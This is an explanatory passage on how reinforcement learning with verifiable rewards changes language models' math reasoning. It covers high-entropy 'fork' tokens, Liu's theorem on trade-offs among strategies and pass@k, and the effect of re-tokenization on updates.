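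The tokens that gained most in log-probability tended to have low probabilities in both models. When the researchers excluded the least likely tokens, which together held 5 per cent of the probability, from training rollouts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved substantially less. This suggests that rare tokens matter to training, but the benefit could come from rewarding useful ones or from penalising mistakes.

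They also tried multiplying advantages by 1 + α(1 − π), which gives rare tokens more weight, and compared this with Yang and colleagues' rule, which gives them less. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.1 per cent with DAPO, 43.8 with their rule and 43.1 with Yang and colleagues' rule. The gap between the two rules was wider at pass@16, where DAPO scored 57.9, their rule 62.3 and Yang and colleagues' rule 53.6. They used a smaller upper clipping limit for Yang and colleagues' rule because training was unstable at the usual one, which may explain part of that gap.

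### Training only at the forks

If a few choices determine the path, training might need only the tokens at those choices. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used entropy to look for these tokens. Across more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "since" and "suppose", which often start a new step. The tokens with the lowest average entropy included word endings and fragments of code.

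Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, using either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average answer length.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top fifth | Length, all tokens | Length, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
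| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on the other four-fifths alone worked much worse, as expected, because a nearly certain token has almost no gradient. Leaving those tokens out improved the larger models, which is more surprising. The longer answers may explain some of the gain, since they let a model check its work more. A trial with Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, but its AIME scores were so low that Wang and colleagues considered it less convincing.

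A token left out of the loss can still change in probability, because updates at the forks change the same weights. The experiment therefore shows which tokens supply a useful training signal, not which tokens change. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also altered some choices the original model had been confident about, which would help explain why entropy was the least efficient guide to replacing tokens.

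Training mostly did not change which positions were forks, where the model is uncertain about the next token. In answers from the trained Qwen3-14B, about 87 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the original model's top fifth, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. But the preferred token at a fork can change while the model stays uncertain, so the trained model may still take different paths.

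### Strategies shared across problems

A run of choices at forks can amount to a general approach, such as using algebra or drawing a diagram. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training as a change in how often a model uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, and the model picks it with probability w_j. The success rate on a problem is then

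p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Let f_j be the strategy's average success over all the problems. Training for a time τ changes its probability from w_j(0) to

w_j(τ) ∝ w_j(0) · exp(τ f_j)

The exponential comes from the natural gradient, which raises each strategy's logit in proportion to its advantage. All problems share the same w, so a strategy that works on most of them becomes more common on the rest.

Suppose 80 per cent of problems need algebra and 20 per cent need geometry, and each attempt with the right method has a 50 per cent chance of success, while the wrong method always fails. A model that uses algebra on 70 per cent of its attempts at any problem, and geometry on the rest, has an average pass@1 of 31 per cent. If training raises the share of algebra attempts to 80 per cent, average pass@1 rises to 34 per cent. But pass@1 on the geometry problems falls from 15 to 10 per cent, and average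 pass@16 across all problems falls from 98.4 to 96.3 per cent.

Liu's main theorem states when such a loss is unavoidable. No change to the mix of strategies can help some problems without hurting any others exactly when one can give every problem a positive weight y_x such that

Σ_x y_x q_xj is the same for every strategy j

With these weights, moving probability between strategies doesn't change the weighted total of success, so a gain on one problem requires a loss elsewhere. In the example, each geometry problem needs four times the weight of an algebra problem.

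The condition holds whenever each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Being the best at some problem isn't enough, as Liu's counterexample shows. Its first strategy solves three problems with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.5, its second with 0.9, 1 and 0.5, and its third with 0.96, 0.96 and 1, so each is best on one problem. But taking probability from the first and second strategies in the ratio 6 to 4 and giving it to the third raises the success rate on the second and third problems and doesn't change it on the first.

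For the original model to overtake the trained one at large k, it must also be true that the problems hardest for the original model can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. If a successful strategy can also solve them, training still lowers success on some problems, but the two models' curves need not cross.

### How far the strategy model fits real training

The most important assumption is that each strategy's success rate on each problem stays fixed. Training can also teach a model to carry out a strategy better. If each method in the example came to solve 80 per cent of its own problems instead of 50, success on geometry would rise from 15 to 16 per cent despite the shift towards algebra. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can move along a frontier but never widen it depends on assuming that training doesn't produce this kind of improvement.

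Real models can also choose a strategy after reading the problem. At the opposite extreme, where each problem has its own policy, Liu proves that the exact update never lowers success on any problem. A language model falls between these extremes. It can learn to recognise geometry problems, but a preference for algebra learned on other problems can still spread to them through the coupling between prefixes described earlier.

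The requirement that only one strategy can solve certain problems is also strict. A softer version of the theorem allows others to succeed occasionally, but less often as the number of strategies grows. With 100 strategies, if each solves its own problems at least half the time, every other strategy must solve them less than about 0.25 per cent of the time. (An appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance on every problem, which contradicts the strict version, though the proof of that version does not need this assumption.)

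GRPO does not follow the exponential rule exactly either, because the ordinary gradient has an extra factor of the current probability. Liu omits this factor when arguing that GRPO stays close to the rule. The main theorem still holds because it covers any change to the mix, but the result about the curves crossing depends on the exponential rule.

Thousands of simulated cases agreed with the theorems, which supports the mathematics but doesn't show that language models behave this way. The only evidence from a real model, which Liu calls indicative, is one set of scores published in Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). For Qwen2.5-7B on the Omni-MATH benchmark, GRPO's lead over the original model shrank from 14.9 points at pass@1 to 3.0 at pass@64, and GRPO trailed by 0.8 points at pass@256. On MATH-500, the two models' pass@k curves had not crossed by pass@256.

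Average scores like these can't test the main theorem, which concerns individual problems. A better test would estimate the success rate on each problem before and after training, with enough samples to separate real losses from noise. It would also have to identify the strategies in the answers, to check whether the problems the model solves less often after training depended on strategies it had stopped using.

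### The same reward with different tokens

Liu's model treats a whole strategy as one choice, while a language model builds an answer from tokens. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) shows that the size of the unit affects which unsampled alternatives gain probability. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. For example, the Qwen2.5 vocabulary contains "The", "T" and "he", so "The" can be written as one token or two.

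The simplest case has four possible words, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". The model samples "ab" and receives a reward. If each word is one token, all four share a single softmax. If each letter is a token, the update changes the choice of first letter and the choice of second letter after "a", but not the choice after "b", so the ratio of the probability of "ba" to that of "bb" stays the same.

The table shows this for several starting probabilities, with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1 for every sampled token.

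| Word | Before | After, whole words as tokens | After, letters as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.309 |
| ab (sampled) | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| ba | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.476 |
| bb | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.095 |

The probabilities of "aa" and "bb" each move in opposite directions in the two cases. With letters as tokens, "aa" gains probability because it shares its first letter with the rewarded word, and "bb" loses probability because it does not. Dong and Qin prove that if "ba" and "bb" start with different probabilities, no reweighting of the update can make the two cases agree unless it reduces the step to zero.

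Rewarding one answer tends to raise the probability of other reasoning paths that begin like it, even if they later go wrong, because they share its early tokens. Treating complete answers as separate options leaves out this effect.

The proof gives each tokenization its own table of logits, so Dong and Qin also measured the effect in neural networks. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on three-digit addition, they split about one token in 25 without changing the text. This changed the weight update 0.56 times as much as replacing the whole batch of eight rollouts. Splitting an early token changed the update more than splitting a late one.

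Ordinary training involves far less of this. When they decoded sampled answers to text and encoded them again, at most 0.08 per cent of tokens changed in any setting. They also trained one version of a model on a fixed set of answers and another on the same answers with a tenth of the tokens split. The version trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs of runs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8.

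### Reweighting old paths or reaching new ones

The overlap in likely tokens is the most direct evidence here that training reweights what a model already had. But a sequence of likely tokens can still be a very unlikely path. Suppose a solution depends on eight choices, each with probability 0.2. The original model would find it about once in 390,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.6, the trained model would find it about once in 60. The chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

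Every token in that solution was plausible from the start, so training only reweighted existing choices. But someone who tested both models with 256 samples would conclude that training had made a new solution reachable. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts a model gets before a path counts as unreachable.

The token overlap is also weaker evidence about the original model than it seems, because Meng and colleagues measured it along the trained model's answers. The original model may give a token high probability after a prefix that it would almost never write. Few of DAPO's preferred tokens had an original probability below 0.01, but an answer with a couple of hundred changed tokens could include around ten such tokens, and each one divides the path's original probability by more than 100.

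The swapping experiments support reweighting in a narrower sense. They show that the original model could already carry out the steps between the important choices, but the trained model supplied those choices. Because the published results are averages over all the problems, they do not show whether the gains came from problems the original model sometimes solved or from ones it never did. Repeating the swaps on problems it failed in thousands of attempts would show how many of the trained model's choices it needs to solve them.

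Liu's theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates. It can explain why reweighting those strategies would make some problems harder, but it leaves out the main ways in which training could add something new, so it cannot settle whether training does.
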